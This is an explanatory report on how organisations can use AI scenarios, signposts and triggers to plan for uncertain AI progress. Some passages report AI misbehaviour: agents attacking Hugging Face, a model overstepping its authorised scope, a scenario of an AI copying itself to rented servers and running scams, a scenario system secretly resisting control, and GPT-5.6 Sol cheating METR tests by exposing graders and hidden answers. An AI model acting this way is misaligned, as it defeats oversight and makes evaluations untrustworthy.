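The British government has explained its method in unusual detail. Officials consulted more than 70 experts for the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which they prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. An updated set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes how they worked:

1. They chose five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that were both important and hard to predict. These were AI's capability, who controls and can use it, its safety, how widely people adopt it, and relations between countries.
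2. For each uncertainty they defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 combinations.
3. They compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.
4. They wrote a full account of each of the five.

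A combination fails the third step if, for example, AI cannot finish long tasks but companies let it run whole departments unsupervised. Of the 27 combinations that the officials dropped, 19 failed this kind of check. The other eight were coherent but lost the vote. The experts voted for variety rather than likelihood, so those eight are not necessarily less likely than the five that won.

The officials also left out anything the British government might do in response, so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario. In 2023 they avoided largely favourable futures, so all five scenarios in the first set describe serious problems, even "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slower than expected.

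### The 2026 revision

By June 2026 AI had changed so much that the Government Office for Science rewrote every scenario. It kept broadly the same uncertainties but separated AI's effect on jobs from its adoption, making six in total, because companies can use AI widely without replacing many people. The office also grouped the scenarios into three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off.

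The office scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. Three of the six scores are enough to show how the scenarios differ.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Britain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | AI adds little to growth, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Cheap models that anyone can download spread widely, and so do cyberattacks |
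| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | AI could do most remote work, but people stay involved and unemployment is stable |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Companies replace staff, unemployment reaches recession levels and profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system secretly resists control |

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score but very different labour markets. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and companies use AI mainly to produce more. In Transformation Economy, companies use AI to cut staff, and only half of the people they replace find new jobs. A pension fund that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 still could not tell which of these economies its members would live in.

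Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes, and the office added it to balance risks with opportunities. However, none of the 2026 scenarios combines capable AI with low adoption, as the 2023 scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI" did, with a score of 5 for capability and only 2 for use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this combination for years to come. The office acknowledges that such a future is possible and says its scenarios generally assume that better AI will lead to more use. An organisation that finds the case for slow diffusion convincing should therefore add a sixth scenario in which AI is capable but little used.

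The set doesn't include a true plateau either, since even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the systems of 2026. The scenarios also end in 2030, with only a short outlook to 2040, so anyone whose plan runs to 2037 has to extend them.

The Government Office for Science says departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely. It gives the Department of Health and Social Care as an example of how to adapt the new ones. Health officials kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, because they thought the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. They extended all three further into the future and made them more extreme. They then interviewed doctors, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to find out whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing from them.

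This gave the department scenarios that its staff could recognise, but it removed both scenarios in which progress slows. A hospital building designed around very capable diagnostic AI could look excellent in all three remaining scenarios and still be a mistake if progress slowed in 2028. The case study describes how officials adapted the scenarios but not which decisions they changed as a result, so it shows that the scenarios were used but not whether they improved decisions.

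### Two other sets

The OECD's scenarios concentrate on AI capability. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four possibilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed nine technical experts and rated AI against human abilities on nine scales, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. They also give a historical parallel for each trajectory. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft rose sharply between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at an accelerating rate.

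To make the trajectories concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated task horizons to mid-2030. In the "continues" case, the horizon keeps doubling at the same rate. In the "slows" case, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in the "accelerates" case each takes 10% less time. Their figures imply a horizon of about two hours for software tasks at the start. If the first doubling takes seven months, these rules have the following results after 56 months:

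| Trajectory | Complete doublings | Task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Slows | 4 | 32 hours |
| Continues | 8 | 512 hours |
| Accelerates | 15 | About 65,000 hours |

The last figure is more than 30 years of full-time work. Under the same rule, the horizon would become infinite after 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1), the most that the doubling times can add up to. An infinite horizon is not realistic, and Hobbs and colleagues report the accelerated case only as "more than a month".

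The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* takes a third approach. It starts with two questions: whether using AI to do AI research makes progress fast or leaves it gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control the most advanced systems. It then tells five stories month by month, using invented companies and giving each story two endings. The stories range from a new "AI winter", when investors lose interest, to an intelligence explosion.

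| Set | Does progress halt for technical reasons? | Does it accelerate sharply? | Does anyone halt it or withhold AI by choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government, 2026 | No, it only slows | Yes, in Take-Off | The US restricts access in Take-Off, but nobody stops development |
| OECD | Yes, in Progress Stalls | Yes, in Progress Accelerates | Policy is one possible cause of a stall |
| Centre for Future Generations | Yes, in Plateau | Yes, in several stories | Yes, in Diplomacy, while in Arms race the US refuses a pause |

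The endings help with planning because they show that a scenario can change direction. In one ending of Plateau, a leading company's final, very large training run fails and AI stocks collapse. In the other, it succeeds, rivals copy the method within months, and criminals soon use a downloadable version to attack small companies and local governments. An organisation that had stopped thinking about AI during the plateau would have little time to react.

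### Testing a training programme

Suppose a government plans to retrain 30,000 office workers who lose their jobs between 2027 and 2031. It will offer 18-month courses in basic software development and bookkeeping, and wants 70% of those who finish to find work within a year at their old wage or better.

To stress-test the programme, officials first list the assumptions it depends on. Junior jobs in software and bookkeeping must still exist when the courses end, about 6,000 people a year must need places, the new jobs must pay as well as the old ones, and the government must be able to afford the programme. The officials then compare each assumption with the five British scenarios.

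| Assumption | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior jobs exist | Fails | Fails | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
| 6,000 places a year are enough | Holds | Doubtful | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| New jobs pay as well | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Government can afford it | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails | Doubtful |

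These are judgements that other officials might make differently, but the first row shows a serious problem for the programme. Even in Slow Burn, the mildest scenario, AI writes nearly all computer code, and software and accountancy are among the sectors that lose most junior work. Officials can therefore agree to change the courses without agreeing on how fast AI will improve.

Next they revise the programme and test it again. Suppose they replace the 18-month courses with six-month ones, choose the subjects each year, and move many of the places to social care, construction, and installing and checking AI systems. That helps in the first three scenarios. In Transformation Economy, where only half of displaced workers find jobs, the programme still misses the 70% target if its graduates do no better than the rest. After 2030, the scenario also has displaced workers moving into care and construction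 at much lower wages, so the programme might help people find work without restoring their incomes. The government then has to decide whether getting people into work or restoring their incomes matters more, and whether to prepare income support as well.

A test like this separates actions that make sense in every scenario from those that depend on one. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit that promotes the use of AI, has sorted proposals for Europe this way, listing 19 measures as worth taking in all its scenarios and 12 as preparation for particular ones. In 2023 the Government Office for Science counted teaching AI skills among its "low regret" options. Such advice has to be specific, as the training example shows, because courses in writing simple code and in checking an AI system's work could both count as teaching AI skills.

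The Government Office for Science recommends two other exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the second, they introduce a shock, such as a trusted policy that fails or a trend that stops. For the training programme, the shock might be that the company supplying its AI tutor withdraws the product halfway through a course.

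### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The British and OECD scenarios have no probabilities. The Government Office for Science treats assigning probabilities as outside the scope of its work, and for the OECD scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues consider the uncertainty too great. However, the experts they asked expected a 2030 that fits the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, although they thought a much wider range was plausible. This gives readers some indication of likelihood, though less than a probability would. The appliedAI Institute does assign probabilities, giving a plateau over the next 36 months a 5% chance, continued progress 50% and accelerated progress 45%.

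Climate scientists had the same argument in *Nature* in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions without saying which were more likely. These scenarios, combined with uncertainty about how the climate responds, led to projections of 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming by 2100.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers can't judge how much to spend on avoiding 5.8 °C of warming unless they know whether it is a remote possibility or a likely one. If experts decline to estimate the odds, he argued, less qualified readers will make up their own.

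Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the emissions scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that scientists can estimate physical quantities from repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on people's choices, which nobody can measure in advance. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that invented probabilities would hide uncertainty behind the authority of experts.

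Schneider's worry applies to AI scenarios. A busy reader who gives every scenario equal weight would infer a 20% chance of a take-off from the five British scenarios and a 25% chance of acceleration from the OECD's four, simply because of how many scenarios each team wrote.

Grübler and Nakicenovic's point is strongest for readers who can influence the outcome. If the US government asked for the probability that governments would halt AI development, the answer would depend partly on its own next actions. A university has almost no influence over that decision, so it can forecast it as an outside event.

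Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult, because the probabilities should add up to 100% only if the scenarios don't overlap and cover every possibility. The British scenarios overlap, since the real future could move from one to another, and the OECD's don't cover every possibility. A sensible compromise is to give rough probability ranges for broad trajectories but not for detailed stories. A university could ask several experts for the chance that progress slows, continues or takes off, and use the whole range of their answers when it compares its plans. The British government could do the same without endorsing a single estimate.

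### Experiments on scenario planning

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the business strategy specialist Paul Schoemaker tested how scenarios affect people's beliefs. He asked management students for ranges that they thought would contain uncertain future quantities, both before and after they worked with scenarios. The students tended to give wider ranges afterwards. This is an improvement only for people who were overconfident and gave ranges that were too narrow to begin with, as most people do.

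In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) report an experiment with about 250 management students. They found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. It also improved the quality of decisions compared with conventional planning tools. The students were working on a case study, with no careers or budgets at stake, so a finance committee may behave differently.

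*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiments most relevant to long-range planning. Experts working in freight transport judged possible investments before and after they worked through scenarios. After a single scenario, they rated an investment more highly if it would be useful in that scenario and less highly if it wouldn't. After several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments. The results did not support the common belief that using several scenarios makes experts less confident in their judgements.

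A board that reads only about Take-Off may come to favour whatever would work in that scenario, so an organisation should never circulate one scenario alone. The preference for flexibility is encouraging because organisations often lack flexible commitments. The university in the earlier example might choose its movable walls after such an exercise.

None of the three studies followed organisations for years to see whether their decisions turned out well. That would be hard to test, because only one future happens and an organisation that chose flexibility and did badly may have been unlucky. The experiments support using scenarios as a cheap way to question a plan, but they don't justify paying for a year-long exercise when a two-day one might have the same effect.

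### Vivid stories and old numbers

Detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress continues at its present pace, a 40% chance that two American companies then dominate the market, and, if both happen, a 30% chance that unemployment reaches recession levels. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. These are the main features of Transformation Economy, yet its account of collapsing entry-level recruitment and mass protests may feel far more likely than 6%. The Istanbul forecasters made the same kind of mistake when they considered an invasion of Poland.

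Schoemaker thought planners could use this weakness, because a coherent story persuades people to take seriously a future they would otherwise dismiss. This works best when readers get several equally detailed scenarios that point in different directions. The British scenarios meet that condition fairly well. The month-by-month stories from the Centre for Future Generations are more gripping, but readers are more likely to remember one invented company and forget the other futures.

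A more recent objection, published by the Swiss business school IMD, is that AI moves too fast for scenario planning to be useful. An OECD paper provides some evidence for this. In it, Hobbs and colleagues expect that if progress stalls, leading systems in 2030 will succeed half the time at software tasks that take people about four hours. The paper appeared in February 2026 and used evidence up to October 2025. The best systems had already reached 12 hours by the month it appeared, according to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science.

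Slow production makes this worse. The first British set is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to keep revising them as AI changed.

But the uncertainties stayed relevant much longer than the numbers. When British officials reviewed their 2023 work for the new edition, they rewrote all the evidence and stories but found that nearly the same uncertainties still mattered. An organisation can therefore keep its list of uncertainties for several years and replace the figures whenever they go out of date. It should discard the whole exercise only if an uncertainty it left out turns out to be important.

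### When companies or governments stop progress

One such question is whether somebody will decide to stop AI development. In the British scenarios, progress slows because of limits on computing power, data or AI methods, or because a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. No British law, American company or international agreement intervenes, and the office's rule against including British policy explains only the absence of a British law.

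Companies did stop some of their work in 2026. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and held back its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a further pause for its most capable models, with no fixed end. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

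A two-week pause hardly matters to a ten-year plan. The shelved release matters more because it created a gap between what AI can do and what customers can buy. The US government's short-lived order in June, which barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, also created such a gap. A university outside the United States could have predicted AI's capability perfectly and still lost access to its AI tutor.

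Of the three sets, the one from the Centre for Future Generations came closest to these events. In its Diplomacy scenario, an AI system copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and steals about $140,000 through scams before its developer shuts it down. The US president asks American companies to pause further deployments. In 2029 the United States and China agree to keep more capable models from the public but let companies continue developing them in private. The real incident came earlier and differed in almost every detail. The resemblance shows that planners before 2026 could have considered a deliberate halt, but a single resemblance doesn't prove that the authors can predict anything.

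Withholding models for a long time could also make later change more abrupt. If companies kept new models private for two years while the task horizon doubled every seven months, it would double about 3.4 times, and the next model they released would have a horizon nearly 11 times as long as the last one. An organisation that mistook the lack of releases for a plateau would then face two years of progress at once.

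Planners can add this question to the British set with little work. They could write one scenario in which AI keeps improving but reaches the public two years late, and another in which governments halt AI training in 2028 and allow it again in 2031. The retraining programme would have more time in both, but it would have to be ready for a sudden restart.

### RAND's crisis exercises

Reading a scenario gives people time to think, which they may not have in a real crisis. In RAND's "Infinite Potential" exercises, participants act as senior American officials responding to an emergency involving advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025) describes one exercise in which players must respond to cyberattacks on the United States before they know who or what is responsible. The uncertainty matters because measures that would deter a hostile government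 would not deter AI agents that nobody controls.

The attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 raised the same problem on a much smaller scale. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Officials who had practised making decisions without knowing the culprit might have handled that week better, but nobody has tested this. RAND's exercises have no comparison group, and their results depend on who takes part and what the organisers put into the scenario.

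Scenario exercises are better suited to finding gaps in a response than to choosing a long-range strategy. A university could run a simple one in two hours by asking its managers what they would do if the company behind its AI tutor withdrew the model three weeks before the exams. If nobody in the room knows who would teach the 600 students in first-year statistics, the exercise has revealed a gap in the university's response and possibly in its hiring plan.

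## How can a plan change as AI advances?

A plan can change as AI advances if its owners decide beforehand what to monitor, what result will prompt a change and what they will then do. Assumption-based planning, which began with the US Army, and adaptive pathways, used in flood defence, help with this. Both methods depend on signposts, which are indicators that show clearly and early enough when a plan should change. Public measurements of AI are often too unclear or too late for this.

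### Assumption-based planning

RAND researchers devised assumption-based planning for an Army exercise that looked thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into the future, which works badly when the world changes abruptly, as it did when the Soviet empire collapsed. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

1. List the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
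2. Find the ones that a plausible event could break before the plan ends.
3. Choose signposts that would clearly indicate that one of these assumptions is weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which usually try to keep the assumption true.
5. Choose hedges, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps with the example of a driver whose car has been unreliable before an important dinner on Friday. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour today whether her car would be free on Friday is a hedge.

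Planners can easily do the second step too narrowly. The Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed because the Europeans asked the troops to leave, because American voters wanted them home, or because the threat disappeared. Dewar and colleagues point out that nobody would have picked the last as the most plausible, yet it happened. They therefore advise planners to ask what could happen rather than what will, and to include people from outside the organisation.

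In one exercise, 16 RAND staff and Army officers imagined waking after thirty years asleep, which was meant to stop them from simply extending trends. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's purpose in that future. The questions showed which changes they thought would matter. A university governor doing the same exercise might imagine waking in 2037 and ask whether large employers still require degrees, or whether most first-year students have a human teacher.

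For the university with the ten-year growth plan, the result might look like this.

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs 200 more lecturers | Trials that compare AI tutors with lecturers | Move lecturers into laboratory and seminar teaching | Hire some of them on five-year contracts |
| 4,000 more people will want its degrees | Graduate vacancies at the employers that take most of its students | Design courses with those employers | Negotiate the right to repay the loan early |
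| Students will attend lectures in groups of 600 | Attendance in the theatres it already has | Add discussion and experiments to lectures | Build a flat floor with movable walls |

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell used signposts when it was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. European governments had informally agreed to limit the Soviet share of their gas market to 35%, but if relations with the Soviet Union improved, cheap Soviet gas could ruin the project. Shell's planners listed the people who might lead a Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. Shell had also hedged by cutting the cost of the platform and refusing to buy other oil companies at high prices. When the oil price fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

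People retold this story because Shell succeeded. Dewar and colleagues took it from a book by Peter Schwartz, and they note that he gives few details of how Shell responded to the Soviet reforms. They also accept that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Dewar describes a less flattering case, in which his team told a manufacturer in late 2000 that all its plans assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning seemed surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

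### The Thames Estuary plan

Assumption-based planning protects an existing plan, whereas adaptive pathways set out several possible sequences of actions and the points at which planners could switch between them. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined this idea with signposts and triggers. In their terms, an action reaches its "adaptation tipping point" when conditions mean it no longer meets its objectives, and the time when this happens is its "sell-by date". The date differs between scenarios, and planners need only a rough estimate of it.

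A pathways map looks like a metro map, with actions as lines and tipping points as the stations where planners change lines. It also shows which early choices would rule out later actions. For example, the Dutch government could protect the land around the IJsselmeer, a large lake, either by letting the lake rise with the sea or by installing bigger pumps to keep it at its present level. If the government chose the pumps, it could no longer raise the lake to store fresh water for droughts.

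London's flood defences show how such a plan changes in practice. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the first Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. One of its thresholds is how often the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, closes against very high tides. As the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains, each closure takes time away from maintenance, so the agency allows an average of no more than 50 a year. Higher walls upstream would let more tides pass safely, so the barrier would close less often. The agency therefore projects when closures will reach the limit and aims to raise the walls before then.

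The plan has already changed. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, an upgraded or new barrier must still be working by 2070. But the agency must now choose the design by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also moved the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and found that planning the downstream defences would take 10 to 15 years, not the five it had allowed. An organisation can therefore misjudge its own lead time as well as the threat, and it should check both.

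The agency changes the dates in its plan more readily than the actions. It proposes to change the years by which the walls must reach their planned heights, but not the heights themselves. The university could likewise decide now what to do once AI tutors teach as well as lecturers, then revise only its estimate of when that will happen.

An organisation that watches AI needs to check its signposts at least twice a year, so it could not copy the Environment Agency's timetable. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. At the average rate since 1990, the sea at Southend rises by less than two centimetres in five years. In the same period, a task horizon that doubled every seven months would grow about 380-fold, and one that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold.

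### Calculating a trigger for AI

Suppose a bank needs 18 months to reorganise its software department and wants to finish by the time AI has a task horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. It has to begin while the horizon is still much shorter. If the horizon doubles every d months, the trigger for starting is a horizon of 160 ÷ 2^(18/d) hours.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Trigger |
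|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 6.2 | About 2 hours |
| Four months | 4.5 | About 7 hours |
| Seven months | 2.6 | About 27 hours |

In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. A bank that expected the horizon to double every four months should therefore have begun about three months earlier, while one that expected it to double every seven months could still wait.

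The measurement is less precise than it looks. When METR used only tasks it has never published, the same model's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, seven minutes above the first bank's exact trigger. METR's margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction. But an error of that size is only one doubling, so if the doubling time were four months, the bank would be four months early or late. A wrong doubling time can throw the bank's timing off by more, because the error builds up over the whole 18 months.

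If the bank checks the horizon every six months, it may notice almost six months late that the horizon has passed the trigger, so it should allow 24 months instead of 18. This lowers the trigger from 7 hours to 2.5 if the bank expects fast doubling, and from 27 hours to about 15 if it expects slow doubling. Even the bank that expected slow doubling should therefore have begun by May 2026, when METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

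### Signposts for different organisations

METR measures its horizon mostly on software tasks, so the measure suits a bank's programmers but is a poor guide for many other organisations. In a January post on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. It also warned that a horizon of X hours does not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than X, since some work is worth automating only at a success rate above 98%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but METR's figures imply a horizon of only about an hour at 80%.

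| Organisation | Useful signpost | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with its own programmers | Task horizon on software | It resembles their work and gives an early warning |
| Hospital | AI's error rate on the hospital's own past scans | Published tests may not match its patients or machines |
| Law firm | Price of reviewing a contract, including a lawyer's check | AI may be good enough long before it is cheap enough |
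| Small accountancy firm | Clients lost to cheaper rivals | It can change quickly and has few long commitments |
| University | Trials of AI tutors, and graduate vacancies | They bear directly on posts and student numbers |

Results on capability tests usually change first, but a fall in price can suddenly make it worthwhile to use an ability AI already has. If a trainee reviews a contract for £60 and AI does it for £90, a law firm has no reason to switch. But if the price of AI halves every year, the review will cost £45 next year, less than the trainee charges now.

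The most relevant evidence is how often an AI system makes mistakes on the organisation's own work. An organisation can measure this cheaply by testing each new system on a set of old files that have known answers and that it never publishes. The set has to be large enough, because with 20 files a single mistake changes the measured error rate by five percentage points. METR estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, which a hospital could collect but a small firm probably couldn't.

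Rivals' adoption of AI is a late sign that a plan should change, and sometimes a false one, because rivals may be copying one another. Lost clients and lower fees are better evidence than announcements of AI adoption. If the main danger is that customers will leave, testing AI's abilities is no substitute for watching customers.

Dewar and colleagues recommend deciding who will monitor each signpost, because the planning office is often the wrong choice. At the university, the admissions office could track applications and the statistics department could test AI tutors.

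### Three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol

Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost should be unambiguous and impossible to fake. METR's attempt to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had problems with both conditions. The model often cheated, and METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

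The result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

A bank with a 7-hour trigger could ignore the difference between the three estimates, because all of them are above 7 hours. A bank with a 27-hour trigger would wait if it used the estimate from METR's usual rule, but begin if it used either of the others. If the highest estimate is right, AI has already passed the 160-hour level the bank was preparing for. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

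Besides the problem of cheating, METR's measurement has a limited range. No task in its set is longer than 30 hours, and for the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. METR's readings are unreliable above 16 hours, so the bank with the 27-hour trigger had chosen a signpost that would become unreliable before it reached the trigger. The bank could have avoided this by checking the measurement's range when it wrote the plan.

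Public signposts can also arrive late or not at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure models some time after their release and may skip some. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication because METR had used confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

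An organisation should therefore plan what to do when a reading is unclear. The bank could agree that a disputed reading justifies cheap preparations, such as retraining a few teams, but never dismissing anyone.

### False alarms and late triggers

The Environment Agency's limit for the Thames Barrier is an average of 50 closures a year. The barrier closed 50 times from mid-2013 to mid-2014, but it had closed five times or fewer in most years since it opened, and by 2020 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures. If the agency had acted on that one year, it might have raised the upstream walls decades too soon. It projects future closures from the usual height of the highest tides, which varies less than the weather.

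Averaging prevents false alarms but uses up warning time. A bank that took readings every three months and waited for three high ones in a row would lose six months of warning.

Being ready too early rarely costs the same as being ready too late. Suppose the bank doesn't know whether the horizon doubles every four months or every seven. If it uses the 7-hour trigger and doubling is slow, it will be ready 13.5 months early. If it uses the 27-hour trigger and doubling is fast, it will be ready nearly eight months late. If each month early costs £0.1 million in idle staff and systems, and each month late costs £0.4 million in lost business, the two mistakes cost about £1.35 million and £3.1 million. The lower trigger is then better if the chance of fast doubling is above about 30%. If a month early and a month late cost the same, that chance would have to be above about 64%.

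Using several signposts can reduce both false alarms and missed changes. Suppose each of three signposts has a 10% chance of giving a false alarm in a year and an 80% chance of detecting a real change in time.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one particular signpost | 10% | 80% |
| Act if any of the three passes its trigger | 27% | 99% |
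| Act if at least two pass their triggers | 3% | 90% |

Requiring two out of three signposts is better in both respects than relying on one. The figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the signposts fail independently. A model that has learnt to cheat may do well on several tests at once, and one exciting product launch can affect rivals, customers and employers together. So the bank would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as METR's horizon, the bank's own error rates and the fees its competitors charge.

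An organisation can also attach different actions to different triggers. At 7 hours the bank might stop signing long contracts for office space and map which teams do which work. The remaining steps would then take less than 18 months, so the bank could set a higher trigger for the expensive ones.

### Contingency plans with authority to act

A trigger saves little time if the organisation then has to debate what to do. Suppose the university's governing board meets every three months and usually discusses a major change at two meetings. The board could take up to six months to respond to a trial of AI tutors, even if everyone agreed.

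The board could hold that debate now. It might resolve that if two of three named trials show AI tutors to be as good as lecturers in first-year courses, the planning director must, within a month, stop advertising permanent first-year posts and start filling vacancies with two-year contracts. The resolution would fund the change, name the person who judges whether the trials meet the standard, and let the board reverse the change by a vote. Because the trials could be wrong, the board should authorise only reversible steps in this way and keep for itself any decision to close a department.

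*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), similarly recommends that the US government make contingency plans for AI risk scenarios so that officials can act quickly. AI companies currently choose whether to share information about dangerous capabilities. One plan would set out how to make sharing and testing compulsory if voluntary cooperation proved inadequate. CNAS also wants government, companies and non-profits to rehearse their responses together and to review what went wrong after each incident.

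CNAS argues that AI develops much faster than governments normally make policy, and that effective safeguards take time to build. It adds that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned people against nuclear power. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* similarly concludes from its research on advanced AI that governments must develop their tools and plans long before a crisis. RAND is also looking for "no regret" investments that would benefit society even if the danger never appeared.

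Neither organisation has tested whether the contingency plans it proposes would make a government respond better to an AI crisis. A plan for compulsory testing would need to define "inadequate", for example as a company's refusal to provide test results within 30 days of a request. Without such a trigger, officials would have a plan but still argue about whether to use it. They might also need Congress to grant the powers beforehand, which is harder than writing the plan.

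### Anthropic's pledge to pause

People can also change a commitment before it binds them. Anthropic had pledged to pause developing its AI if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

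That is a serious argument, since a pause by one company does little for safety if its rivals take its place. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive. Anthropic paused some training later in 2026, but outsiders could no longer use the old pledge to predict when it would do so again.

In the terms of assumption-based planning, a government that expects AI companies to stop at a certain level of danger is making an important and vulnerable assumption. It should watch for changes in the companies' policies and have a hedge ready, such as its own power to require tests.

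The same temptation exists inside every organisation. When the trials of AI tutors succeed, the university's planning director may find reasons to raise the standard. Some revisions are justified, as when the Environment Agency moved its deadlines after studying new evidence. To make unjustified revisions harder, the board could require written reasons for any change to a trigger and a six-month delay before the change takes effect. It should also choose commitments that it would want to keep even if its competitors made none. One example is a promise to stop hiring permanent lecturers for first-year courses once AI tutors match them, because a university that hires on two-year contracts can still teach as many students as its rivals.

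## What should an organisation do now if AGI may come early or late?

An organisation should favour actions that are useful whenever AGI arrives, take some extra precautions against an early arrival, and keep long projects that would be valuable enough if AGI came late. Almost all of these precautions have downsides, so it has to decide which are worth taking.

### Weighing an action by three factors

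The value of an action depends on how likely AGI is to arrive at each possible date, how much of the action's benefit would come before that date, and how much difference the action would make if AGI arrived then. Planners can estimate these three factors for each date, multiply them together, and add up the results across all dates.

Suppose the university with the ten-year growth plan can afford only one of two projects. It could spend a year redesigning its first-year statistics course around AI tutors, or it could launch an accountancy degree that would need six years to attract enough students. The invented figures below cover three periods in which AI might begin to rival lecturers.

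| | By 2030 | 2031 to 2040 | After 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 35% | 40% |
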